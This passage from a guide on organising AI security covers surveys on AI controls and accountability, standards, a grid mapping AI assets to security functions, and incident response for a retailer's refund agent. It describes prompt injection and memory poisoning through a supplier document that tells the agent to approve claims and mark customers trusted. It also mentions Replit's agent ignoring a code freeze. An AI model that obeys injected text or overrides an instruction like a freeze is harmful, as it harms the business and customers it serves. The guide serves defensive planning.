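Duplicated reviews are the easiest to spot, because developers answer the same question on two forms or the two teams give one system different risk ratings. Gaps are harder to see, but a ticket that the teams keep reassigning to each other is often a sign of one.

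The market is still changing, which is another reason for caution. Zeltser, who helps maintain a catalogue of 239 products for defending AI systems, finds that established vendors have already extended their tools to AI-generated code, training data and the platforms that run models. More than one in ten of those 239 products have already been acquired. According to IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, Jake Williams, a faculty member at the research and advisory firm, expects that the right tool in 18 months will probably look unlike anything on sale today. A company can drop a product at renewal much more easily than it can close a department built around it.

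### Placing specialists inside the programme

Adding one or two specialists to the existing team gives the company the missing skills without a second review process. The specialists join reviews that involve a model, run the adaptive tests and teach colleagues to handle the simpler cases. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* reports that NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, predicts most organisations will need dedicated AI security specialists. NeuralTrust benefits if buyers believe this, but those specialists could work within a single programme.

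The company then depends on very few people. On the assumptions above, one specialist can review five systems a year, so a sixth has to wait. If the specialist resigns, the company loses their knowledge unless colleagues have taken part in the tests.

A specialist without authority is the worse failure, because the company appears from outside to have dealt with the problem. One respondent to the SANS survey said the job was to "draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore." In such a company, serious findings stay open after launch, exceptions have no expiry date, and the specialist learns about a new AI agent only when the company announces it. A short written rule helps more than a more senior job title. It should specify which findings stop a launch and who may overrule the specialist, and require whoever does so to sign for the risk.

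Specialists inside the existing security programme look like the best choice for most companies that buy their models and run a handful of AI systems. A separate team becomes reasonable when there is enough work to keep it busy, or when the company trains models whose weaknesses nobody outside the company will find.

### What organisations do

Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, who created the AI Defense Matrix, published their *AI Security Decisions Report* in September 2026. It draws on a survey of more than 300 security professionals. The questions covered assets, controls and decision-makers, so the answers provide more evidence about tools and accountability than about team structure.

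SANS Institute's *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026) did not use a random sample, but invited anyone whose job includes securing AI to answer ten questions anonymously in about five minutes. People who follow SANS or the two researchers behind the survey were more likely to see the invitation, and people who care about AI security were more likely to accept it, so the results probably describe organisations that pay more attention to AI security than most. Several colleagues could also have answered for the same company.

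Even in this group, general-purpose security tools and processes were the most common way to secure AI. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) ranks features built in by AI and cloud providers second, controls that organisations made themselves third, and products made specifically for AI security last. Zeltser writes that this order surprised him, given how many AI security products exist.

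The ranking shows what organisations use, but not whether it works. Respondents were least likely to have dedicated controls for the three assets that make agents possible: the orchestration layer, runtime data (prompts, retrieved documents and memory) and agent identities. Runtime data and agent identities were also the assets they most often named as their greatest worry.

A "dedicated" control here means one set up specifically for that asset. An agent whose account falls under the ordinary rules for service accounts has no dedicated control, but it still has some protection. The result for agent identities may therefore partly reflect sensible reuse of existing controls. That explanation is less convincing for runtime data, because ordinary tools can't tell an instruction from a complaint.

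A shortage of products doesn't explain the gap either. Almost half of the products in Zeltser's catalogue are marketed as protecting runtime data, more than for any other purpose. Buyers may doubt that these products work, or may not have considered them yet. ETR, a technology research firm, found a similar lag among its respondents, of whom 20% had no security controls specific to agents and only 3% had deployed them broadly in production.

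Accountability for AI security decisions is also unsettled. In Zeltser and Yu's survey, the chief information security officer (CISO) or central security leadership was mainly accountable at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not decided who was accountable.

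Respondents in that undecided group were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. Zeltser infers that organisations that have made a deliberate decision are the ones with controls. That is plausible, but the undecided group was only about 38 people (one in eight of 300). If a fifth of them had no dedicated controls, the finding would rest on about eight answers. Low AI use could also explain the pattern, since a company with little AI may have had no reason to appoint an owner or buy a control.

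Other surveys have produced different answers about who is in charge. In 2025, Security Magazine reported figures from Acuvity, an AI security vendor, in which chief information officers led AI security at 29% of enterprises and CISOs came fourth at 14.5%. Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* reports that more than half of respondents to a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) and Google Cloud named the security team as the main owner of protecting AI systems. The surveys asked about different roles, and leading AI security, protecting AI systems and being accountable for decisions can belong to three different people. Respondents' job titles matter too, because people in security may be quicker to name their own department.

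### Why a low risk score is weak evidence

A survey of 113 CISOs by IANS and Artico Search, which recruits security executives, seems to show that stronger security programmes reduce AI risk. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that CISOs with more mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, while those with low-maturity programmes rated it at 7.8.

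The same CISO supplied both answers, and one who believes the programme is good will tend to rate the risk as low, whether or not the belief is right. The comparison includes no incident counts or test results that could correct a mistaken belief. In IANS's published benchmark data, 71% of organisations had not tested their AI systems at all, so some of the low risk scores may come from companies that have done no testing. A high risk score can be a good sign if the CISO gave it after reading an honest test report.

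Mature programmes may reduce risk, and the 4.1-point difference is large. Running the same attack test on companies at both ends of the scale would be a useful follow-up.

The survey's findings on ownership have a similar weakness. Of the CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years, 74% said ownership of AI governance was clear and 81% controlled the AI security budget. Among the pessimists, the figures were 40% and 50%. Clear ownership is worth having for other reasons, but CISOs have an obvious interest in concluding that they should control the budget. Steve Martano of Artico presents the survey as a corrective to data from vendors, and it does remove the vendors' bias, but its respondents are buyers with a bias of their own.

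### What the standards assume

Standards bodies face a similar choice, and NIST has consistently extended its existing guidance. Its draft profile for AI, by Megas and colleagues, builds on the general Cybersecurity Framework and is still unfinished. NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026, and the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

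The new name comes from a presidential direction, described in Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal terminology. A company that sees "super intelligence" in a NIST document need not assume that the term covers only unusually powerful systems.

NIST has also been preparing overlays, called COSAiS, that adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. It takes the same approach to incidents, building on existing guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and refers to the Cybersecurity Framework throughout. But the agencies add that agents' autonomy and hacking ability raise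 new considerations. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update of SP 800-61, the agency's general guide to incident response, among its future tasks.

Other bodies have written standards specifically for AI:

- ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Organisations can seek certification against it.
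- ETSI EN 304 223, from the European telecommunications standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI published it around the turn of 2026, building on a voluntary code from the UK government.
- The AI Controls Matrix, which the Cloud Security Alliance released in 2025, groups its control objectives into 18 domains.

The two approaches often ask for the same thing. Both want an organisation to know what it has:

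| | NIST, extending a general framework | ETSI, writing for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Keep inventories of the software, services and systems the organisation manages | Keep an inventory of AI assets, including how they depend on one another |
| What AI adds | The draft profile's components to protect include models, agents, keys, integrations and permissions | The requirement already assumes AI assets |
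| Who could do it | The team that keeps the existing inventory | The same team, with help from whoever builds the AI system |

The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix also resembles older standards more than its title suggests. Zeltser and Yu match their AI assets to nine of its domains. Only one of these, "Model Security", is specific to AI, while the other eight have names that would fit any security standard, such as supply chain management and infrastructure security.

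ISO/IEC 42001 differs more, partly because much of it isn't about security. It requires an organisation to assess how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. For the retailer, that would include asking whether a fraud model rejects honest claims more often for some customers than for others. A security team may have little to contribute to that question, so adopting the standard will usually bring in people from legal, product and data science. Involving them is a good reason to set up a governance committee, but not a second security team.

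A company can therefore follow an AI standard with one programme, recording each control once and noting every standard it helps to meet. Which standard to follow depends partly on the company's regulators and customers. KPMG (2026), which sells advice on this subject, expects that regulators may start using NIST's voluntary profile as a benchmark for diligence. European customers may ask about ETSI or ISO standards instead.

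### Marking the 48 cells

A company can use the AI Defense Matrix to decide between one programme and two based on its own systems. The matrix's eight rows are types of AI asset, and its six columns are the functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each of the 48 cells describes a job, such as detecting poisoned training data. Zeltser and Yu combine two assets into one row when the same team would defend both with the same tools, so the rows also give a first guess at which assets each team should be responsible for.

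Suppose the furniture retailer has three AI systems. The support agent runs on a vendor's model and issues refunds. Developers use a coding assistant. A small model flags returns that look fraudulent. The retailer's data scientists trained it on old claims and run it on a rented server.

For each cell, the head of security asks who does this job today. "As is" means an existing team can do it with its current tools and procedures. "Extend" means an existing team can do it after changing a scope, a setting or a document. "New" means the retailer has no working control and no obvious owner for one. The row names below follow the later version in Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI*, and the marks are illustrative.

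| Asset | Govern | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-workload platforms | Extend | Extend | Extend | Extend | As is | As is |
| AI coding and orchestration tools | Extend | Extend | Extend | **New** | **New** | As is |
| AI-generated code | Extend | Extend | Extend | Extend | As is | As is |
| AI traffic | Extend | Extend | Extend | Extend | As is | As is |
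| AI model | Extend | Extend | Extend | **New** | Extend | Extend |
| Training data | Extend | Extend | As is | **New** | **New** | Extend |
| Runtime AI data | Extend | Extend | **New** | **New** | Extend | Extend |
| AI agent identities | Extend | Extend | Extend | **New** | As is | As is |

Existing teams can cover 40 cells, ten without any change and 30 after some change. If the server running the fraud model fails, the infrastructure team restores it like any other server. If someone steals the agent's credentials, the identity team revokes them. Dependency scanning needs extending, because a coding assistant may name a software library that doesn't exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious one under that name.

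The other eight cells need a new control and an owner. One of them is testing the support agent for prompt injection. The technique extends ordinary security testing, but nobody at the retailer has ever run hundreds of adaptive attacks, so the job is new to the organisation.

One AI security specialist could own five of the eight: testing for injection, searching for poisoned training data, defending prompts and memory, monitoring both, and watching for agents that use their permissions in unusual ways. The head of data science could own two, noticing when the fraud model's decisions drift and deciding when to quarantine a dataset and retrain. The security manager on call should have the authority to switch off the support agent, since one specialist can't be available at all hours. Hardly any products address response, so the retailer can buy little to help with that last job.

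Based on these marks, the retailer needs to hire one specialist and does not need a second programme. But its 30 extended cells, at three working days each, add 90 days of work for teams that already have full schedules. A budget that pays only for the specialist will leave most of that work undone.

The total of 40 out of 48 does not measure how much AI security resembles application security, because Zeltser and Yu include an asset only if defending it takes something specific to AI. The grid therefore leaves out most of what ordinary security already handles. The cells also differ greatly in importance. Protecting runtime data is one cell, and so is writing a policy on licensing training data. When Zeltser and Yu launched their survey through SANS Institute, Zeltser wrote that they were not certain they had grouped the assets (the grid's rows) correctly.

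The grid depends on what the company buys. If the retailer replaced its fraud model with an outside service, it could drop the rows for training data and workload platforms, which contain two of the eight new cells. It would then depend on the supplier to do those jobs and would have to check that the supplier does them.

A team can also bias the marks in its own favour. It may overstate what its tools cover if it wants to keep AI work, or overstate the gaps if it wants a bigger budget. To limit this, every "As is" cell should include the name of the person who does the job and the date when somebody last tested the control on an AI system. A cell with no date should become "Extend" until someone has run the test.

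## Writing and rehearsing an incident response plan for AI systems

The furniture retailer's grid gave the on-call security manager the authority to switch off the support agent. To use that authority well at two in the morning, the manager also needs to know what justifies a halt, which switch to use first and what to save before using it. An incident response plan settles these points in advance. Its general part sets out roles and phases, and each runbook (many security teams call it a playbook) gives the steps for handling one type of incident.

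The retailer can buy little help with this. Of the 239 products in Zeltser's catalogue, nine are for response and two are for recovery. Ordinary tools may already handle many of the tasks involved, but much of response is making decisions, which the retailer has to do itself.

### A new plan or an updated one

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is probably the most detailed public guide. In a post about its release, *Defending AI Systems* (2025), the Coalition argues that agents create problems that traditional playbooks weren't designed to handle. Yet the framework keeps the phases of NIST's general guide: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a final review. It leaves everything that isn't specific to AI to guides like NIST's.

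Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, put more weight on what is new. They write that AI security is "not simply an extension of traditional cybersecurity", and that conventional practices alone cannot fully deal with the threats to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). They want response frameworks and runbooks tailored to AI supply chains and to the different ways organisations deploy models.

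The priorities come from a small group of experts. The researchers interviewed senior people in AI governance, cybersecurity and AI development, then held a workshop where 14 participants refined and scored the options. Seven more experts judged how hard each option would be to carry out. The cost-effectiveness score combines an option's importance, the effort it needs and how much others are already working on it.

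The workshop's experts ranked response frameworks and runbooks third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. They apparently thought them inexpensive for what they achieve, or neglected. So few people scored the options that a couple of different participants could have changed the order.

Several of the paper's authors have disclosed commercial interests. Three work for Irregular, which tests and audits the security of AI companies, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND, the research institute where several of the others work, gave independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for bias.

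Irregular has more to gain from the second-ranked recommendation, on standards for testing AI systems by attacking them, than from the one on runbooks. But another author works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells incident response services, and the disclosure statement does not cover the company.

ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* argues that organisations should update their existing incident response plans, supplier management and training to cover AI. ISACA is a professional association for IT auditors and security staff. It also sells courses and credentials in AI security, so it stands to gain when its members seek more training.

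Public bodies have also mostly built on existing incident response. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes its approach as a way to extend it. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, takes its five phases from NIST's guide to ordinary computer incidents.

Gekker and colleagues also advise adapting proven methods first and building new ones only where AI-specific risks require them, so the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because they have different kinds of organization in mind. A company that trains frontier models has to plan for a foreign intelligence service stealing the weights, or for its own agents attacking the machines they run on. The retailer needs its existing plan with a few steps changed and two or three runbooks added.

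### What counts as an incident

The first change to an incident response plan is the definition of an incident, which determines who is called. The Coalition for Secure AI sorts AI security incidents into five groups, according to whether they affect data, the model, its deployment, the infrastructure or users' interactions with it. But its executive summary has a different list, which adds biased decisions and gradual loss of accuracy. Both lists also include criminals' use of AI to write phishing emails, although these attacks use AI rather than target it.

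A plan that sends all of these to the same on-call manager will swamp that person. The retailer can instead route each one by the response it needs. A convincing fake invoice is handled under the existing fraud runbook, while a fraud model that slowly becomes less accurate goes to the data science team on Monday. The retailer uses the AI runbooks only for AI incidents in the strict sense.

Harmless but unexplained actions are hard to triage. The Coalition's example of a rogue agent closes the curtains when a user types "thanks". An action like this doesn't justify paging anyone, but if nobody can explain it, it may be the first visible sign of an injection. The retailer could log the first such action and treat a second of the same type within a day as a suspected incident.

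### Who may stop the agent

In the Coalition for Secure AI's table of roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does the work, and both consult legal and compliance staff. Consulting first makes sense for a model that approves mortgages, because stopping it may break a promise to customers. But when an agent pays out money, waiting for a lawyer to answer on a Saturday could be expensive, so the retailer should let the on-call manager stop the agent first and consult afterwards.

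The rule also has to cover uncertainty. OpenAI's responders apparently had no such rule in June, and let a flagged test go on. A workable one for the retailer might be:

- The on-call manager may disable the refund tool on suspicion alone.
- The manager must shut down the whole agent if there is confirmed harm that a narrower step has not stopped, or if nobody has explained the suspicious activity within 30 minutes.
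- The head of customer service may ask for a restart but cannot order one.

The rule leans towards stopping the agent because a false alarm only means that staff issue refunds by hand for an hour, whereas ignoring a real one lets the agent keep paying refunds.

Before an incident, the team also has to start keeping the records investigators will need: the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and the documents and notes it read, all linked by session. Asking the model the same question later can't replace these records, because it may answer differently. The team also needs saved copies of earlier instructions, regular snapshots of the agent's memory, and a way to reach the agent's controls when the usual login is down.

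### Detecting and confirming an incident

Alerts, on-call rotas and severity ratings carry over to AI incidents, but the sources of alerts change. The first sign may appear in business records that security tools don't monitor, such as a rise in refunds of exactly £100. The Coalition for Secure AI lists user complaints and vendor alerts among the channels an organisation should open. For the retailer, that means giving finance and customer service staff a number to call and telling them to report unusual refunds.

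Confirming an incident is harder with an AI agent than on a website because the same input may not reproduce it. An engineer who hears about a suspicious refund will naturally send the agent the same complaint again, but if the attack works one time in ten, five replays have about a 59% chance (0.9^5) of all looking normal. Normal replies therefore don't rule out an attack. The engineer should use the record of the original session to find out what the model had read just before it requested the refund.

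Until it knows otherwise, the team should assume the attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow, as David C tells designers to do. The team can then rate the incident's severity within minutes, because the list of tools already exists. For example, the rating would be low for an agent that can only look up opening hours.

### Levels of containment

In a conventional incident, responders can disconnect a machine. An AI agent has several connections that responders can cut separately, and cutting a more limited one leaves more of the service running.

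| Level | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one tool | Refunds, while the agent still answers questions | Harm through other tools, or private data in replies |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Every tool that depends on the agent identity | Temporary keys that stay valid until they expire; other credentials the agent has obtained |
| Return to an earlier model or instruction version | Faults that a recent change introduced | Poisoned memory or documents |
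| Shut down the agent | All new replies and actions | Payments already in a queue; copies running elsewhere |

When the harm clearly comes through one tool, disabling that tool is the right first step. Developers have to build a switch for this in advance, ideally in the orchestration software. A line in the system instructions is not a substitute because the model can ignore it, as Replit's AI agent ignored a code freeze.

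Revoking credentials is the most familiar step and works almost the same way for AI systems as for other software. It is the better choice when nobody knows which tool the attacker is using. Responders must also look for everything the agent could have obtained while it was running, which OpenAI failed to do in its first clean-up in July.

Response plans often include returning to an earlier version, but this helps in only some cases. If last week's edit to the instructions removed a sentence about photographs, restoring the old text may fix the fault. If a poisoned document caused the fault, the old version will still read it. An older model may also be easier to attack, because going back undoes any later retraining against known attacks. The vendor may also have withdrawn the earlier version.

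The plan needs a fallback for when the agent is shut down, or managers will hesitate to order the shutdown. The retailer's fallback can be as simple as a web form and staff who still know how to issue refunds. If the agent has replaced most of the people who did this work, the company should work out before an incident how many complaints the remaining staff can handle in a day.

The Coalition for Secure AI adds steps that depend on how the system works, though these steps can destroy evidence. For an agent with memory, responders isolate sessions and reset what the agent has stored. For a system that searches documents, they quarantine the suspect source.

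### Saving evidence first, mostly

The Coalition recommends taking forensic copies before containment, including the state of the vector database, which lets a model search text by meaning. This is sound advice for a memory reset, which would otherwise erase the text that caused the incident, but poor advice for revoking credentials. If copying the database takes 20 minutes and the agent makes 20 tool calls a minute, it will make 400 more calls before its credentials are revoked.

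The retailer can avoid the conflict by splitting containment in two:

1. Disable the tool or revoke the credentials. This stops the harm and leaves the stored text alone.
2. Copy the memory, the documents and their search index, the system instructions and the settings, and record the exact model version.
3. Ask the model vendor and any platform provider to keep their own logs, which the contract should oblige them to do.
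4. Only then reset memory, remove documents or rebuild anything.

An organisation that runs its own model should copy the weights as well. The copies will contain customers' messages, so someone has to control who can read them and decide when to delete them.

Investigators will probably want an AI tool to read through thousands of sessions. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that such tools can become targets too and recommends running them in isolation. In a prompt injection case, the logs contain the text that misled the first model, and it could mislead the tool as well. That text can do less harm if the tool can only summarise and has no access to email or the internet. The team should also test its chosen tool on real attack logs in advance, because the hosted models that Hugging Face first tried refused to analyse such logs.

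### Removing poisoned memory and documents

Deleting the malicious text is often not enough, because the agent may have saved other text based on it. Suppose a supplier's assembly guide contains a hidden instruction to treat every cracked leg as an approved claim and to note that the customer is trusted. The agent reads the guide during a hundred conversations and writes a note in each. Removing the guide leaves those notes in place, and each will influence the model the next time the customer it describes writes in.

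The team therefore has to trace the poison forwards:

1. Find the earliest bad action, and the text the model had read before it.
2. List every session that read the same text.
3. List everything those sessions wrote, including memory notes, summaries and messages to other agents.
4. Quarantine all of it and repeat the search for anything that read those items in turn.
5. Rebuild the search index from the clean documents, so that no copy of the deleted text remains in it.

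This works only if each note is stored with a record of the session that wrote it. Otherwise the retailer has to restore a snapshot from before the attack and lose every legitimate note written since. That may still be the quickest option for a shop, where the notes are mostly a convenience, but a hospital would have to consider the loss more carefully.

Training data needs the same care. The Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to track users' inputs because they may end up in a later training set. The retailer trains its fraud model on old claims. If refunds from the incident go into that data as ordinary paid claims, the next version will learn to treat such claims as honest. Staff should mark the records from the affected period and keep them out of training until they are corrected.

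Within the plan, the strongest case for a distinct control is the removal of poisoned text. Responders already know how to restore an earlier version of a database, but no malware scanner will detect an ordinary sentence saying that a customer is trusted. The framework includes sample playbooks for attacks on memory and on retrieved documents.

### Testing before restart

In ordinary incident response, a team patches the flaw, confirms that the attack no longer works and restarts the system. For an AI agent, the amount of testing needed depends on where the team makes the fix.

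If the developers changed the refund tool to reject claims without a photograph, a few tests are enough, because the tool applies the same rule each time. Changing the system instructions or moving to a newer model only makes the failure less likely, so a few clean replays are little evidence that it is fixed. In that case, the team needs to run hundreds of attempts with varied wording before it restarts the agent.

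A fix in the tool is therefore both safer and quicker to check. The retailer might restart in stages: first answers only, then order lookups, then refunds that a person approves, and finally refunds up to the old limit. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends this kind of phased return, with closer monitoring and formal approvals. Each stage should have an end date, because human approval that was meant to be temporary may otherwise continue until staff approve requests without reading them.

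The post-incident review needs little change for AI systems. The Coalition suggests holding it within one or two weeks of resolving the incident and giving every action an owner and a deadline. The retailer should also add the attack to the tests it runs whenever the model or its instructions change.

### Notifying regulators and customers

Most duties to report an incident depend on the harm and the industry, not on whether a model was involved. The Coalition for Secure AI lists some of these duties. In the United States, separate federal laws cover critical infrastructure, financial privacy and health records, and all 50 states have their own breach notification laws. The EU has NIS2 for critical infrastructure, DORA for financial institutions and the GDPR for personal data. If the support agent reveals customers' addresses, the retailer's ordinary data breach procedure applies.

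Many legal deadlines run from when an organisation becomes aware of a breach, but it can become aware gradually, for example when the first sign is a strange refund. Responders should record when they first suspected an incident, when they confirmed it and when they learned that it involved personal data, so that a lawyer can decide which of these times starts the deadline.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents involving those systems to national authorities. The European Commission published draft guidance on this duty on 26 September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents*. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on this reporting among the Commission's plans for 2026.

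The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and set fixed dates for the rules to apply (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 for the systems in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring. A lawyer would need to determine whether the reporting duty in Article 73 was formally postponed too, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from the main requirements for these systems. The duty probably has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

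The retailer's refund agent is unlikely to be high-risk. A chatbot that screens job applicants could well be high-risk, so a company that uses one should put the 2027 date in its plan now and check the date again next year.

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate obligations since 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It is not always clear when these obligations require a report. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required a report that OpenAI submitted, though Hennis writes for a company that sells AI Act training. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

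### How many organisations have rehearsed

Two 2026 ISACA surveys are the main evidence on rehearsal, and news coverage has described the more quoted one imprecisely. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports from ISACA's State of Cybersecurity survey that 71% of organisations have run no AI incident response exercise, 3% have mature, formal runbooks for AI incidents, and 30% have not begun to address the subject.

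The 71% is a European figure. Hinton (2026), in *Adopted, Not Rehearsed*, reports that 64% of more than 1,800 security professionals worldwide had run no exercise, compared with 71% of the 494 in Europe. If the worldwide total includes the Europeans, the figure for everyone else is about 61%. Two other percentages in Mascellino's article match Hinton's European column, so the 3% and the 30% are probably European too, which would make the 3% about 15 people.

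| Result | Survey | Worldwide | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI incident exercise | State of Cybersecurity | 64% | 71% |
| Regular AI incident exercises | State of Cybersecurity | 8% | 5% |
| Mature, formal runbooks for AI incidents | State of Cybersecurity | Not given | 3%, probably |
| Not begun to address AI incident response | State of Cybersecurity | Not given | 30%, probably |
| Does not know how quickly it could halt an AI system | AI Pulse Poll | 56% | 59% |

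Hinton also reports that 17% of organisations worldwide include AI incidents in broader exercises and 16% plan to start. With the 64% and the 8%, these add up to 105%, so some answers overlap. The 16% are presumably part of the 64%, which would mean that a quarter of the organisations without an exercise intend to hold one.

The question's scenarios go beyond attacks on AI systems and include leaks through AI systems (24%), phishing and fraud that criminals carry out with AI (23%), and misuse of generative AI by employees (21%). A company that has only rehearsed a deepfake phone call can therefore report an AI exercise without ever having practised stopping an agent. In this respect, the survey overstates how ready organisations are. But some of the 64% may run no agents, and others may have practised useful steps, such as revoking an account, in an ordinary exercise.

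In the second survey, the AI Pulse Poll, 56% of more than 3,400 respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident (ISACA, 2026). Another 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. In Europe, ISACA found that 59% did not know and 21% thought half an hour would be enough.

These answers reflect individual respondents' knowledge, which may differ from what their organisations can do. The respondents work in audit, governance and privacy as well as security, and a privacy officer may have no reason to know how to stop an AI system. "An AI system" is also vague, since blocking a public chatbot takes a minute and stopping an agent that runs much of a warehouse may take a day. The 32% also reported only what they believe, and a test might show that they are wrong.

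In the same poll, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, and another 39% did not know whether a documented process existed (ISACA, 2026). The remaining respondents, about half, presumably work for organisations that have no such process or don't test it regularly.

Other figures also suggest that more companies have plans than rehearse them. Hinton, who writes for an insurance news site, reports on a survey of 3,200 IT and security decision-makers for Cohesity, which sells backup and recovery products. In that survey, 39% said their response and recovery plans comprehensively covered attacks on AI systems. Hinton adds that insurers ask about plans and exercises in general on their application forms. A company can truthfully answer yes without ever having rehearsed an AI incident.

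Organisations could close much of this readiness gap with little work. The gap is the difference between what they would need in an incident and what they have in place and have tested. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, in which the responsible people talk through a simulated incident. That is a lot to ask when 58% of ISACA's respondents call their teams understaffed. A company that already holds exercises could use one a year to rehearse an incident involving an AI agent. It would need to write a new scenario but wouldn't have to add a meeting.

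### A tabletop exercise for the support agent

The retailer's exercise takes two hours. The on-call security manager, a developer who works on the agent, and people from customer service, finance, legal and communications sit around a table. A facilitator reads out events one at a time and asks each person what they would do. The scenario uses the poisoned assembly guide, with illustrative times and numbers.

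| Time | The facilitator announces | The group has to decide | A weak plan shows when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 14:00 | A support worker has noticed nine £100 refunds for cracked legs, none with a photo | Is this an incident, and who takes charge? | Fraud, support and security each think it belongs to another team |
| 14:05 | The head of customer service is not answering the phone | Stop the refund tool, revoke the credentials, or wait? | The manager has the authority but not the password |
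| 14:20 | Finance can still see refunds leaving the bank | Who can stop payments already in the queue? | Nobody from finance is on call |
| 15:00 | The logs show that the agent read the same guide before every refund | What to copy, and whom to tell at the supplier and the model vendor? | The developer says the guide would already be gone |
| 16:30 | The team removed the guide and restarted the agent, and the refunds have begun again | Where else could the instruction be? | Nobody can list the notes the agent has written since the attack began |
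| 17:00 | One reply contained another customer's address | Does the law require a report, and from when does the deadline run? | Nobody wrote down when the suspicion began |

The 16:30 event is the one to keep if time runs short. A team that has only handled websites will expect the problem to end once the guide is dealt with, and will learn about memory with less harm in a rehearsal than from a real attacker.

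The facilitator can then ask how much staff would have to check. Suppose the agent makes 20 tool calls a minute across all its conversations, staff need two minutes to review each call, and one call in ten is a refund of up to £100.

| Time from first bad action to halt | Tool calls to review | Staff time | Most the retailer could have paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | £1,000 |
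| 60 minutes | 1,200 | 40 hours | £12,000 |
| 3 days | 86,400 | 2,880 hours | £864,000 |

Checking an AI system's calls takes one person an afternoon if the system is halted after five minutes, and a full working week if it is halted after an hour. Most of the calls will be harmless, but the team can't know which until it has checked them. Software can shorten the work a good deal by setting aside calls that neither changed anything nor showed anyone private data.

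In the last row, nobody notices the attack for three days, so cutting the halt from 60 minutes to five saves only 1,100 reviews out of about 87,600. A fast switch is worth having, but it helps only once someone in finance or customer service can recognise a bad refund and knows whom to call. A daily cap on total refunds, written into the tool's code, would limit the loss even if nobody noticed the attack.

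Discussing how to halt an agent in a tabletop exercise doesn't show that the halt works. After the exercise, someone should revoke the agent's credentials in a test environment and measure the time until its last tool call. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends running such technical drills alongside tabletop exercises and measuring response times. The retailer can then replace its estimate of "under an hour" with the measured time and the date of the test.

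### Signs of an untested plan

Some weaknesses are visible on paper, to anyone who reads the plan with the actual system in mind:

- The first step is "take the model offline", although a vendor runs the model and the retailer can only disconnect from it.
- The plan promises a halt within a certain time, but there is no record of anyone measuring it.
- The person with the authority to stop the agent needs a colleague's account to do so.
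- The plan tells responders to restore an earlier version, and nobody has checked that one exists.
- It covers the customer chatbot and omits the coding assistant, which can reach more systems.
- It has no steps for serving customers while the agent is off.
- Past exercises all ended on schedule and led to no changes.

A first exercise on a new type of system nearly always reveals a problem, such as a missing phone number or a log that nobody can open, so a clean result probably means that the facilitator made the exercise too easy.

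## Reviewing vendors that supply or use AI

Several parts of the retailer's incident response plan depend on other companies. For example, the model vendor holds some of the logs, and only the platform provider can operate some of the switches. If those companies haven't agreed to help, the on-call manager will find out during an incident. The retailer should get that agreement during vendor review, both from suppliers that sell AI and from those that have added AI to other products.

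A review has six steps:

1. Find the AI features in products the company already uses.
2. Rank the products by what their AI can reach.
3. Ask each vendor questions that suit its rank.
4. Check the answers that matter most.
5. Put the important promises in the contract.
6. Review again when the model, its permissions or the companies behind it change.

Most companies with a vendor review process already do steps two to five in some form. The first and last steps need the most work, because vendors add and change AI in products the company approved long ago.

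### Finding the AI and ranking it

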